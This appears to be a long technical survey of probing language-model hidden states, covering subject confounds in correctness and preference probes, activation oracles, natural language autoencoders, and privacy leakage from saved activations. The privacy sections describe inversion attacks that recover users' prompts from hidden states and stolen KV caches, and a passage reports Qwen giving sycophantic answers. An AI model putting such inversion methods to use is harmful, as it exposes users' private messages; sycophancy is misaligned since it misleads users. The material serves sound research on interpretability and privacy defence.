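The probe trained on trivia was close to useless on GSM8K, and training it on more trivia questions didn't help. Probes trained on GSM8K itself did reasonably well, so the hidden states contain information about success on these problems, but along a different direction from the one learned from trivia. The trivia probe did work on sums like "5 plus 2", which suggests that it struggles with multi-step reasoning rather than with mathematics as a subject.

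### What hidden states add to what is already known

Another way to handle subject is to let the baseline use it. Kazei did this with the three categories of factual questions described earlier, where the model's accuracy was 62.2, 33.3 and 19.5 percent. If the categories were equally large, a baseline that predicted "wrong" for every question would be right 61.7 percent of the time, and one that predicted the more common outcome in each category would be right 69.8 percent of the time.

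The hidden states predicted correctness 2.4 points better than the best baseline over all questions, 3.0 points better within one category, and 2.5 points worse within the obscure questions. Results varied between folds by 3.1 to 6.3 points, so none of these differences is convincing. Kazei suggests this is because correctness depends on the outside world and the model need not represent it at all, whereas a refusal is the model's own decision and must be encoded somewhere.

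A high score from hidden states alone can therefore be misleading. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) combined hidden states with a baseline that used information from the models' outputs. In one task, the label depended on whether an identifier existed in a fixed knowledge base, and the identifier alone predicted the label with an AUROC of 0.983 for a Qwen model. Adding hidden states to the baseline raised AUROC by only 0.0016 for Qwen and 0.0040 for Llama. On multiple-choice questions, where hidden states alone did worse, adding them to the baseline raised AUROC by 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama.

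In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026) used a baseline that covers more than subject. They used one model's hidden states to predict whether another model would answer the same question correctly. The first model's states can reflect the question's subject, wording and general difficulty, but not whether the second model has recalled a fact. They tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B on three sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics questions.

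On the full test sets, a model's own states predicted its correctness little or no better than another model's states did. This fits the routing result, in which Qwen's states predicted GPT-OSS's correctness better than GPT-OSS's own states did. But any two of Ashuach and colleagues' models were both right or both wrong on about 80 percent of factual questions and 75 percent of mathematical ones, so a probe that predicts one model's success will usually predict the other's.

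They therefore scored the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. They didn't retrain the probes on these questions, because each model's labels would be the opposite of the other's. On factual questions, a model's own states now had an advantage of about 5 percent, which was statistically significant in all nine comparisons. They still had no consistent advantage on mathematics. Some of what a factual correctness probe detects is therefore specific to the model, but most of its performance comes from features of the question that another model's states also reflect.

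### Comparing answers to the same question

The subject can't help at all if the probe only has to compare answers to one question. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, built this into training. For each of 50 questions they subtracted the average state for the wrong answers from the state for the right one:

d = h(question, right answer) − average of h(question, wrong answer)

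The probe is the average of the 50 differences, and it picks the candidate answer with the highest score. Whatever the subject contributes equally to all four answers cancels out, so that contribution alone would leave the probe guessing, with 25 percent accuracy.

Gemma-2-2B answered 66.5 percent of ARC-Challenge science questions correctly this way, compared with 44.4 percent when choosing by the probabilities it assigned to the answers. For Llama-3.2-1B, the figures were 44.7 and 35.0 percent. The direction learned from ARC also raised scores on MMLU's high-school biology and world history by 5 to 22 points for all three small models tested.

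Armstrong and colleagues found that the directions for ARC, MMLU biology and TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, were mostly close to perpendicular. They take this to mean that models encode different kinds of correctness separately, which would explain why probes often fail to transfer. However, the ARC direction raised Qwen-2.5-1.5B's biology score by 20 points, even though it was nearly perpendicular to the biology direction. The biology direction itself gave no improvement, probably because it was noisy, as MMLU has few validation questions per subject.

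This method needs candidate answers and a forward pass for each, so it can't predict whether the model will succeed before it starts writing. It also depends on the answers' format. When Armstrong and colleagues used the ARC direction to choose among five answers that a model had written to trivia questions, accuracy fell from 36.0 to 35.3 percent. Perfect choices would have raised it to 46.7 percent.

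### A preferred task or a maths problem?

Probes for preferences have the same weakness. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, gave Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B two tasks at a time and recorded which one each model chose to complete. From these choices they calculated a utility μ for each task. An earlier report on the project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, gives the formula

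P(A chosen over B) = Φ(μ_A − μ_B)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If task A's utility is higher by 1, the model chooses it about 84 percent of the time. A linear probe then predicts a task's utility from the hidden state at the end of that task's prompt, with no second task present.

Gemma often chose maths and fiction and avoided harmful requests. The earlier report objects that the probe may only detect that a task is a maths problem. To test this, Gilg and colleagues sorted 6,000 tasks into 14 topics and left out one topic at a time. The correlation between predicted and measured utility fell from 0.867 to 0.834 for Gemma and from 0.943 to 0.872 for Qwen.

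A probe that had only learned to recognise familiar topics would have lost more. But the probe could still be using a broader property shared by several topics, such as whether a request is harmful. In the earlier report, the probe had a correlation of 0.82 on unseen topics, compared with 0.35 for one trained on text embeddings. After a reader objected that the embedding model had only 22 million parameters, the author tried one with 8 billion. It did almost as well as a probe on Gemma before instruction training, which had 0.63. The probe on the instruction-trained model still did best, but the smaller embedding model had made its advantage look much larger than it was.

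A more direct test keeps the tasks the same and changes the preference. The earlier report used system prompts that expressed love or hatred for subjects such as cheese and cats. For tasks about the named subject, the change in the probe's score correlated at 0.95 with the change in how often Gemma chose them. In a harder version, the task might be a maths problem about cheese, with one prompt expressing love for cheese and dislike of maths, and another the reverse. The correlation was still 0.88. A probe that detected only whether the task was a maths problem would give it the same score under both prompts.

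The new preference is written in the prompt, though, so a good text classifier's scores might reflect it too. Gilg and colleagues checked this with a prompt that gave the model an evil persona. They compared 500 harmful tasks with harmless ones on the same topics, each followed by a response that carried it out. Gemma's probe scored the harmful versions 4.52 lower on average under the default persona, but 1.15 higher under the evil one. A probe on text embeddings of the same conversations scored them 3.23 lower under the default persona and 1.01 lower under the evil one, so the gap shrank but didn't reverse.

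The score's reversal on matched topics is good evidence that the probe detects more than subject, but it doesn't show that the probe measures preference accurately. Across ordinary tasks, the probe's scores had a correlation of only 0.243 with the evil persona's utilities, so they account for about 6 percent of the variation in those utilities. Gilg and colleagues also found that probes remain biased towards the persona they were trained on.

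The direction also affects which of two tasks Gemma chooses. Gemma had about a 99 percent chance of choosing a task when the direction was added to that task's hidden states and subtracted from the other's, and about a 1 percent chance when the signs were reversed. A random direction of the same size had no effect.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to calculate AUROC within each subject and average the results, so that no pair compares two subjects. This requires subject labels and enough wrong answers in every subject. If a subject has 100 test questions and the model gets 90 right, only ten are wrong. For a probe with no skill, the standard error is

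√((90 + 10 + 1) / (12 × 90 × 10)) = 0.097

so its AUROC could easily come out anywhere between 0.31 and 0.69. With 20 questions, two of them wrong, the standard error is 0.22. The average over 57 such subjects would still be fairly precise, with a standard error of about 0.03, but the results for individual subjects would mean almost nothing.

Balancing right and wrong answers within each subject means that recognising the subject no longer helps the probe during training. In the medical and law example, the operator could keep ten right and ten wrong answers from medicine, and 40 of each from law, but this discards half of the 200 questions. Weighting keeps them all, but each wrong medical answer must count nine times as much as a right one, so the probe depends heavily on ten questions. A balanced probe's probabilities also need the same kind of correction as a subject probe's when the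 mix of questions changes. In medicine, the correction turns a predicted 50 percent chance of a correct answer into 90 percent.

A subject-only baseline takes the least work. The operator computes the model's accuracy in each subject on the training questions, uses it as the score for every test question in that subject, and measures how much the probe improves on those scores. The hard part is deciding how narrow the subjects should be. Questions within a broad subject can still differ in difficulty, and the probe may be picking up on those differences. Narrow subjects can have too few questions, and an accuracy estimated from ten can easily be 15 points off. If future questions will come from the same mixture of subjects and the operator only wants to flag likely errors, this baseline may be enough.

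Holding out subjects is the strictest of these tests and takes the most work, since MMLU would require 57 separate probes. The operator has to hold out related subjects together, or a probe tested on college biology will have trained on high-school biology. The operator also has to score each probe within its held-out subject, because pooling the results would bring back the comparisons between subjects. Even then, a low score could mean either that the probe relied on subject or that the hidden states encode success differently in the new subject, as they seem to for trivia and GSM8K. Training a second probe on the held-out subject helps to distinguish these explanations, but it requires labelled examples from that subject.

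## Reading properties without training a classifier for each

A probe needs labelled examples of the property it predicts. An operator with a probe for MMLU's 57 subjects who also wants to find questions involving a child has to label several hundred more questions and train another probe. The alternative is to train a language model once to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in words. The AI company Anthropic hopes that such models can serve as probes "on demand".

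### From LatentQA to Activation Oracles

In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) built an early reader from a copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each training prompt combined an instruction, such as to act like a pirate, with a user's message, such as a question about the colour of the sky. A stronger model wrote questions and answers about how the assistant would behave. Pan and colleagues saved the original model's states at layer 15, inserted them at the reader's layer 0, and trained the reader to give the stronger model's answers.

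Some of the 16,732 examples omit the states of the instruction, because the reader could otherwise succeed just by recovering the instruction's words. The states of the user's message still reflect the instruction through attention. When asked for facts such as which sport an athlete plays, the reader was 32.2 percentage points more accurate than linear probes and 38.2 points more accurate than earlier readers.

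Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained readers on a much wider range of tasks. Suppose an operator has saved Qwen3-8B's hidden state at the last token of the question about Hermit's driveway, taken from layer 18, halfway up the model. To find out whether the question concerns law, the operator would do the following:

1. Write a prompt containing the layer number, a placeholder token for each saved vector, and the question "Is this text about law?"
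2. Run the prompt through the oracle's first two layers.
3. Rescale the saved vector and add it to the oracle's own state at the placeholder.
4. Run the remaining layers, in which the tokens of the question attend to the placeholder and pick up information from the vector.
5. Compare the oracle's scores for "Yes" and "No" as the next token.

If h is the oracle's state at the placeholder and v the saved vector, step 3 computes

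h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

For example, if h is (3, 4), which has length 5, and v is (0, 200), the oracle rescales v to (0, 5), adds it to h, and continues with (3, 9). Rescaling lets one oracle accept vectors from different layers, but it discards the length of v. The oracle therefore can't use the differences in size that the Microsoft team plotted for its four domains.

The training set had about a million examples. In about 600,000 of them, the oracle had to predict the words before or after the saved states, a task that requires no labels. Another 336,000 were yes-or-no questions based on seven classification datasets, covering properties such as sentiment and verb tense, and 64,000 came from LatentQA. For Qwen3-8B, training took about 10 hours on one H100 processor.

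### Results on unseen tasks

Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on seven classification datasets left out of training. The dataset closest to subject classification paired news articles with questions such as "Is this article about Sports?" Each dataset had 250 examples, and the oracle received one vector from near the end of each text. The oracles did better than untrained copies of the same models, which scored close to chance. The comparison didn't include a classifier given the article itself, so it doesn't show whether the oracles beat a simple word-count classifier.

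Harder tests required information that wasn't in the text. Karvonen and colleagues used 20 copies of Gemma-2-9B, each fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. An oracle trained only on the original Gemma named the word 21 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for the best earlier method of interpreting the activations.

They also fine-tuned models on facts about 100 invented people and gave each model only a person's name. Oracles for the open models correctly answered about 14 percent of questions about that person, compared with 5 percent for untrained copies. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 35 percent correctly. When asked directly, the open models themselves answered more than 80 percent correctly.

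### Describing a vector without a question

An oracle helps only if someone thinks of the right question. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a system, developed at Anthropic, that doesn't need a question. It uses two copies of the model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, turns an activation into a few short paragraphs, and the other, the reconstructor, turns those paragraphs back into an activation. The reconstructor sees only the text, so it can succeed only if the text contains information about the original activation.

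The score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here ĥ is the reconstruction and h̄ the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1.

Both copies first learn from Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the texts that produced the activations, which brings the score to about 0.3 or 0.4. Reinforcement learning then makes the verbalizer more likely to produce descriptions that allow accurate reconstruction, while the reconstructor keeps training on those descriptions. The finished systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

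A person or another model classifies an input by reading the description and looking for the property. With Claude Opus 4.6, accuracy on the classification test rose only from 83 to 86 percent during training, so better reconstruction helped little. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also say that a language model given the full text would probably score well on all their tests.

The descriptions often contain invented details. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage never mentioned. Claims about a text's theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, which is encouraging for subject classification. Claims that recurred at several tokens were also more likely to be true.

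The descriptions are most useful when nobody knows what to look for. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began. This led the researchers to training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

Accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description. If a verbalizer always wrote "cookery" for legal texts, the reconstructor could learn that "cookery" meant legal text. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B in which the initial training used implausible statements instead of sensible summaries. The resulting system reconstructed activations almost as well, but 99.3 percent of its statements were implausible.

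Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely affected reconstruction. That is good evidence against a code hidden in the exact wording, but a consistent false statement would survive translation too.

### Guessing from reconstructed text

A reader can get the right answer without finding the property in the vector. It might recover words such as "trespassers" and "damages" from the activations, then infer the subject from those words, as any language model could from the text. Researchers call this text inversion. The reader might also ignore the vector and answer from what it learned in training.

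In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) tested both explanations on six categories of facts from the kind of test on which LatentQA had beaten linear probes. A LatentQA reader for Llama-3.1-8B averaged 0.64, and so did the ordinary model when given the text and the question. With Ministral-8B, the ordinary model averaged 0.68 and the LatentQA reader 0.61.

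They then trained another model to reconstruct the text from Llama's activations and gave the reconstructed text to an ordinary Llama. That Llama's accuracy also averaged 0.64 over the six categories. The test therefore can't rule out that the LatentQA reader worked by reconstructing the text, though it may not have.

To test whether readers rely on their own knowledge, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a model on invented people with invented attributes. Readers without this training got every question about these people wrong. When instead only the reader had learned the invented facts, a LatentQA reader still gave answers matching them 12 to 45 percent of the time, depending on the attribute, though those answers can't have come from the other model's activations.

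The secret-word test is a better control because the prompts are the same for all 20 fine-tuned models. As *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) points out for a similar test, a method that doesn't use the activations can't be right more than one time in 20, or 5 percent. Karvonen and colleagues report 21 percent, well above that limit.

Natural language autoencoders pass this kind of test too. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied existing verbalizers to 12 models with secret words, and the descriptions included the word at 14 to 27 percent of token positions. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and recovered the word for most of the models they tested. But fine-tuning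 a model on one secret may leave an unusually strong trace in its activations, so these results may not hold for subtler properties.

Another control keeps the nearby words the same and changes what came before them. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, gave Qwen3-32B complete puzzles and versions with key information missing. They inserted the same neutral phrases into its reasoning on both versions and asked an oracle whether the model lacked information. The oracle gave the same answer for both versions in 53 of 54 pairs and reported missing information for 59 percent of the complete puzzles.

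The simplest control is to ask the question without activations. When Jakkli and colleagues did this for topics censored in China, the oracle detected censorship in seven of nine trials, compared with five of nine with activations. An operator asking about law can also swap in the vector from a medical question. If the oracle still answers "Yes", the answer doesn't depend on the saved vector.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) reconstructs readable text from the activation as an explicit first step, then answers questions from that text. A person can check the text, but a poor reconstruction may mean that the method failed, not that the activation lacked the information.

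### Wrong answers and blind spots

Jakkli and colleagues also tested whether an oracle could detect sycophantic answers, in which Qwen3-32B changed its choice to match the user's stated preference. They summarise the oracle's AUROC as about 0.55, although it reached 0.60 when the oracle had the activations from the whole answer. A trained probe reached 0.77, but they scored it on its own training data, so its true advantage over the oracle is probably smaller.

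*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) attributes the weak result largely to the oracles' tendency to answer "No" to everything. On a similar task, an oracle's answers were right 50 percent of the time, but the difference between its scores for "Yes" and "No" gave an AUROC of 0.83. That tendency can explain the earlier AUC only if the AUC was calculated from the answers rather than the scores, because a constant bias towards "No" doesn't change how the scores rank the examples.

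The oracle failed more clearly on open questions. When asked what answer Qwen was about to output for a sum, it kept outputting "10" or "12", whether the correct answer was −8,369 or 138. Jakkli and colleagues caution that they didn't check whether the correct number was among the oracle's next most likely answers.

Asking the same question repeatedly can filter out many made-up answers. On a secret-word task where single answers were right 46.6 percent of the time, Bauer and colleagues sampled ten answers for each case and kept only the cases where at least eight agreed. Those made up 19.4 percent of the cases, and the agreed answers were right 94.3 percent of the time.

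Agreement doesn't help if the oracle has learned not to report something. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B on five secret words and trained a separate oracle on each copy's activations. The oracle trained on the "leaf" model was especially bad at finding "leaf", the opposite of what you would expect. The table shows results for the models that gave hints freely and whose fine-tuning used only secret-word data.

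| Oracle's training activations | Secret word named exactly |
|---|---|
| Original model | 94% |
| Model with a different secret word | 71% |
| Model with the same secret word | 35% |

Linear probes identified the word from the fine-tuned models' activations with more than 98 percent accuracy. That figure overstates the evidence that the activations contained information about the word, because activations from the same fine-tuned copy appeared in both the training and test folds, so the probes could have identified the copy instead of the word. The original oracle's 94 percent accuracy is better evidence.

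The oracle probably learned to ignore the word because it was present in all the training activations but was hardly ever the answer. Undoing the oracle's fine-tuning in layers 18 to 23 partly restored its ability to report the word. For the same reason, an oracle trained only on a legal service's activations might become worse at reporting that a text is about law, though Bersia and Gaintseva tested only one base model and five words.

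### Choosing a probe, a reader or the text

If the text is available and there are few questions to answer, an ordinary language model given the text is usually the best choice. It needs no labelled examples, and a person can check its answer against the same text. An oracle receives less information than the full text contains and adds its own errors.

A probe makes more sense when the property is fixed, labels are available, and the model processes a lot of text anyway. An 8-billion-parameter oracle does roughly 160 billion multiplications for a 20-token prompt, almost 700,000 times as many as a linear probe does for all 57 subjects. A natural language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for each activation. Bauer and colleagues gave oracles extra training on specific tasks, but the oracles were never more accurate than simple linear probes. Probes also suit properties that are easier to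 illustrate with examples than to describe in a question.

Readers are most useful when someone has saved activations but no longer has the text or any labelled examples, or wants to investigate a model without knowing what to look for. The reader needs to have been trained for that model or a closely related one. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral to read Llama's activations, accuracy on countries' currencies fell from 0.79 to 0.00. This is less of a problem for lightly fine-tuned versions of a model, and Blasi Núñez and colleagues could reuse autoencoders on them without retraining.

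If a reader reveals a property worth tracking, the operator can label a few hundred new inputs and train a probe for it. The labels should be based on the inputs' text, because a probe trained on the reader's answers would also learn the reader's mistakes.

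## Personal information that hidden states disclose

People tell chatbots about their health, families and money. The hidden states that a model computes from these messages can reflect this information, and someone who never sees the messages can still get access to the hidden states.

### Who might have the states without the text

While a model generates text, the software stores the attention keys and values of earlier tokens in the KV cache. A service may keep this cache for later requests or move it to other machines, whose operators then hold numbers computed from the user's words.

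A second possibility is a partner that runs part of the model. Some models are too large for one machine, so several parties each run a few layers and pass the activations along. *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* (2025) describes a participant that does its share of the computation as usual but also records the activations it receives. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025) adds outside safety auditors, who may receive hidden states to check a model for factual errors or jailbreaks.

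Researchers also keep archives of activations, like those built in earlier sections, and these can easily outlast the conversations they came from. *Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) reports that in September 2025 Anthropic's retention period for consumer chats was 30 days for users who opted out of training and five years for those who didn't. When a chat is deleted at the end of that period, any copy of its hidden states on a researcher's disk remains until someone deletes it separately.

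### A trait, a fact or the exact words

Suppose a user writes, "I'm allergic to penicillin and I have a dental abscess. My granddaughter can drive me to the pharmacy. What should I ask for?" Someone with only the hidden states could learn three things from them.

| Disclosure | Example | What it usually takes |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute inference | The user is probably over 55 | Labelled examples of users of known age |
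| Recovering a stated fact | The user is allergic to penicillin | Labelled examples of each possible allergy |
| Reconstructing the wording | The whole message | States for every token, and either the model's weights or a trained inverter |

Attribute inference means predicting a personal characteristic that the person didn't state. For example, a user who mentions a granddaughter who can drive is probably at least 55, even if they never give their age. Detecting an allergy that the user wrote down is different, because a probe only has to find it. In both cases, the examples used to train the probe must come from the same model as the hidden states, unless whoever holds the states has a general-purpose reader that already works on that model.

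Reconstructing the message discloses the most, because anyone who recovers it can read the allergy and guess the age. It also avoids a weakness of attribute inference. *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* points out that long prompts often contain several values of the same attribute, which makes a single prediction confusing. An age probe might predict the granddaughter's age instead of the user's.

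### From overlearning to inverted embeddings

Researchers knew about this kind of leak before chatbots became common. In *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, Song and Shmatikov (2019) trained small networks on one task, then trained a second classifier on each network's last hidden layer to predict something else. The second classifier predicted race with 62.2 percent accuracy from a network trained to tell men's faces from women's, compared with 42.5 percent for always guessing the most common race. Using a network trained to predict a Twitter user's age from a tweet, it picked the tweet's author from 151 users with 38.5 percent accuracy, compared with 6.9 percent for guessing.

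Song and Shmatikov called this overlearning. Even when they trained the gender network only on faces of one race, its activations revealed race in new photographs 61 to 62 percent of the time. They argued that overlearning is a problem for privacy law, which requires companies to disclose why they collect data, because nobody can list in advance everything a model will learn to recognise.

Their second classifier needed a lot of labelled data, half as much as the original network. Song and Raghunathan (2020), in *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, studied attackers who have very little labelled data. They noted that with enough labels, an attack is ordinary supervised learning. The worrying case is an attacker who learns a trait for a few people by other means and can then predict it for everyone else.

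Song and Raghunathan used sentence embeddings to distinguish between hundreds of authors, with only 10 to 50 labelled sentences per author. One type of embedding was 1.5 to 3 times as accurate as earlier methods of analysing writing style. It was trained to give adjacent sentences similar vectors, which probably helped because adjacent sentences usually have the same author. Song and Raghunathan also recovered between 50 and 70 percent of the words in a text from its embedding, though not their order.

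*Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for recovering whole passages from their embeddings. The method guesses a text, computes the guess's embedding, and uses its difference from the target embedding to correct the guess. After repeated corrections, it reproduced 92 percent of 32-token texts exactly. It also recovered some information from texts of up to 128 tokens, the longest tested.

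### Recovering prompts from a language model's states

Recovering text from a large language model's hidden states seemed harder than recovering it from embeddings. Embedding models learn to summarise meaning, whereas a language model computes its states to continue the text, and it has more layers and a larger vocabulary. Dong and colleagues found that an earlier method, which searched for the tokens directly, failed on deep layers and produced unreadable text.

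The search has two stages. The first looks for input vectors that produce the observed states when passed through the model's layers. The second replaces each vector with the token whose embedding is most similar. For deep layers, the first stage searches only among combinations of a set of basis vectors, which makes the search easier.

An attack using hidden states from the middle of Llama-3-8B-Instruct recovered a 4,112-token medical consultation with a token F1 of 86.9 out of 100, so roughly seven in eight tokens were right. The attacker needs the model's weights but doesn't need to know what the prompt is about. An attacker without the weights can train a translation model that turns states into text. This method reached an F1 of 81.6 on prompts of about 1,000 tokens, but it requires sample texts similar to the targeted prompts.

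SIPIT, the algorithm from Nikolaou and colleagues that tries candidate tokens one position at a time, made no errors, although they tested it on much shorter prompts. It recovered all 100 of the 20-token test prompts from GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model, in an average of 28 seconds each. On a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B, 10-token prompts took about nine minutes, and the algorithm tried only 0.2 percent of the vocabulary at each position.

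Both methods use the states of every token, so an archive that keeps only the last token's state is much harder to turn back into text. Short messages may still be at risk, because Morris and colleagues started from one vector per text. A linear probe can also still infer attributes, since it needs only one vector.

An attacker who steals a KV cache has more options, and *Shadow in the Cache* (2025) describes three. The attacker can use the model's weight matrices to calculate the input from the cache, or compute caches for candidate inputs until one matches. The attacker can also load the stolen cache into the model and add an instruction such as "Repeat the previous content". The user's conversation is then in the model's context, so the model can repeat it.

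Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that hidden states should have the same legal protection as the prompts they came from. They contrast this with a 2024 opinion by Hamburg's data protection commissioner, who argued that a model's weights aren't personal data because training turns the original texts into abstract mathematical representations. Even if that argument holds for weights, it doesn't apply to a full set of hidden states, because an attacker can recover the user's exact words from them.

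### Age and gender in chat models

Chat models' hidden states seem to reveal a great deal about users in artificial conversations. In 2024, Chen and colleagues reported that linear probes on Llama-2-Chat-13B could identify a user's age group, gender, education and socioeconomic status with 94 to 98 percent accuracy. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat played the users.

In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained text-only baselines on short sequences of words and characters from the same conversations. In the table, the first type of probe reads the state after an added question to the model about the user. The second reads the state at the end of the user's own message, which is closer to what a saved activation would contain.

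| Trait | Most common group | Probe after added question | Probe on user's message | Text-only baseline | Baseline on another model's characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.97 | – |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.90 |

The baseline did about as well as the first type of probe and slightly better than the second. Its accuracy fell when it was trained on GPT-3.5's characters and tested on Llama-2-Chat's, so it had partly learned how one model writes such characters. Garg reports no equivalent test of the probes, but they were trained on the same data and may have the same weakness.

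*Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) also trained probes for age, gender, race and socioeconomic status, using between 442 and 1,282 user introductions per trait. It ended each introduction with a sentence beginning "I think the", which leads the model towards naming the trait. As with the prompted probes described earlier, the resulting hidden states differ from those an ordinary conversation produces.

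Real conversations give much weaker results. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) used about 34,500 conversations with chatbots, from two collections whose participants had reported their own traits. They trained linear probes on the last token's state in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, and kept each participant's conversations within one fold.

The probes usually beat guessing in some of the later layers, but not by much. The highest macro-F1 was about 0.40 when the probe chose among all the groups, and about 0.70 for two groups of equal size, where guessing would give about 0.50. English proficiency was the easiest trait to predict.

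The conversations themselves may be the limiting factor, since a single one probably contains little information about most people's traits. Neplenbroek and colleagues also gave the text of one collection to Kimi K2.6, a much larger model, and asked it to name seven traits. It did better than always choosing the most common group for only two of them, gender and English proficiency. Kimi's results aren't a firm upper limit, because it had no training on the labels and chose common groups too often.

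Some of the personal information in hidden states comes from the subject of the text. In one of the collections, younger participants talked more about job hunting, women more about recipes, and older participants more about climate change. A subject classifier built for a harmless purpose such as routing therefore also provides weak evidence about the user's age and gender. Some subjects are also sensitive in themselves. If a probe labels someone's questions as being about cancer treatment, that label is personal information.

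### A memory with no entry for each fact

The most direct test of what saved activations disclose about a user comes from Fu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference*. They studied hybrid models, in which some layers use attention and the others keep a recurrent state, a block of numbers whose size stays the same however long the conversation gets. In one of their two models, Qwen3.5-2B, the recurrent state consists of 128 × 128 grids. Each new token updates a grid S as follows:

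S′ = α(I − βkkᵀ)S + βkvᵀ

Here v is the new content and k acts as its address. The number β controls how strongly the model writes the content, and α controls how much of the old grid the model keeps. The term I − βkkᵀ first removes part of what the grid already held at that address.

The model has 18 recurrent layers with 16 grids each, so its state contains 4,718,592 numbers. Each number mixes contributions from many tokens, so an operator can't erase the penicillin allergy by deleting a single entry. Removing the sentence about the allergy from the visible prompt doesn't erase it either if the service keeps using the old state.

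Fu and colleagues' hypothetical attacker sees only 8,192 of the numbers in this state, or 0.17 percent, and sees each one roughly. The software rounds each number to an eight-bit code and reports how many bits are 1, so 10110000 becomes 3. A linear classifier then predicts the private information from these counts. It learns from people whose information the attacker already knows, and Fu and colleagues test it on other people, whose histories are also worded differently.

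The histories were artificial, and each one for Qwen contained a private condition, a secret word, and rules for how the assistant should reply to the commands PING, STATUS and VERIFY. Every item had four possible values. Fu and colleagues recorded the hidden state before anyone had asked about the facts or used the commands. They repeated the experiment with new data.

| What the classifier predicted | First run | Second run | Guessing |
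|---|---|---|---|
| Private condition | 83.6% | 89.1% | 25% |
| Secret word | 43.0% | 33.6% | 25% |
| Reply to PING | 50.0% | 47.7% | 25% |
| Reply to STATUS | 43.0% | 43.8% | 25% |
| Reply to VERIFY | 35.2% | 40.6% | 25% |
| Condition and secret word both right | 36.7% | 29.7% | 6.25% |
| All three replies right | 7.8% | 10.2% | 1.6% |

The same 8,192 numbers served for all of these predictions. The private condition was easy to recover, while the other items leaked less.

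The second model, Granite-4.0-H-350M, has a different kind of recurrent layer. Its histories contained one condition and one reply rule. Classifiers correctly predicted the condition for 68.8 percent of the test records in one run and 82.8 percent in the other, and they predicted the rule correctly every time. When Fu and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 2 to the bit counts, which range from 0 to 8, accuracy fell to about 37 to 42 percent for the condition but only to around 70 percent for the rule. The test set had only 32 people, with two records each, so the exact figures are uncertain.

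### Recording first and choosing the question later

In most probing studies, the researchers choose the property first and then decide what to record. Whoever builds an archive has to do the reverse, and Fu and colleagues tested this with a new set of histories:

1. They used the labels for the condition, the secret word and the PING rule to decide how many numbers to record. The options were 512, 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192.
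2. They fixed the choice at 8,192.
3. Only then did they make the STATUS and VERIFY labels available.
4. They trained a new classifier for each of these two rules on the training histories.
5. They scored both classifiers on 128 people who had played no part in the earlier steps.

The classifiers got the STATUS rule right for 47 of the 128 people and the VERIFY rule right for 45. Random guessing would get about 32 right, with a standard deviation of √(128 × 0.25 × 0.75) = 4.9, so the scores are roughly three standard deviations above chance. Both results remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

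This is good evidence that activations recorded for some purposes can reveal information that nobody considered when choosing what to record. The effect is small for any one person, since a guess that is right 36 percent of the time instead of 25 percent is still usually wrong. The improvement matters more to someone who wants to sort thousands of people and can tolerate errors.

Two features of the test also made it easier. The early labels were used only to choose how many numbers to record, and the largest available option performed best, so the choice can't have excluded much that the later tasks needed. The later tasks also resembled an earlier one, because STATUS and VERIFY are the same kind of rule as PING. A stricter test would use only reply rules to choose what to record, then try to predict something unrelated, such as the user's age.

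### After the subject changes

Fu and colleagues tested whether private details fade from Qwen's recurrent state as a conversation moves on. They trained classifiers on the state at the start and applied them unchanged after 4, 12 and 24 turns about public matters. As a control, they used the same public conversations with a different private condition and no reply rules.

After 24 turns, the classifier identified the private condition 42.2 percent of the time, compared with 21.1 percent for the controls. For the reply rule, the figures were 45.3 and 25.8 percent. The condition was harder to recover than at the start, but still partly recoverable. The conversations had fewer than 950 tokens in total, so they don't show what would remain after a long one.

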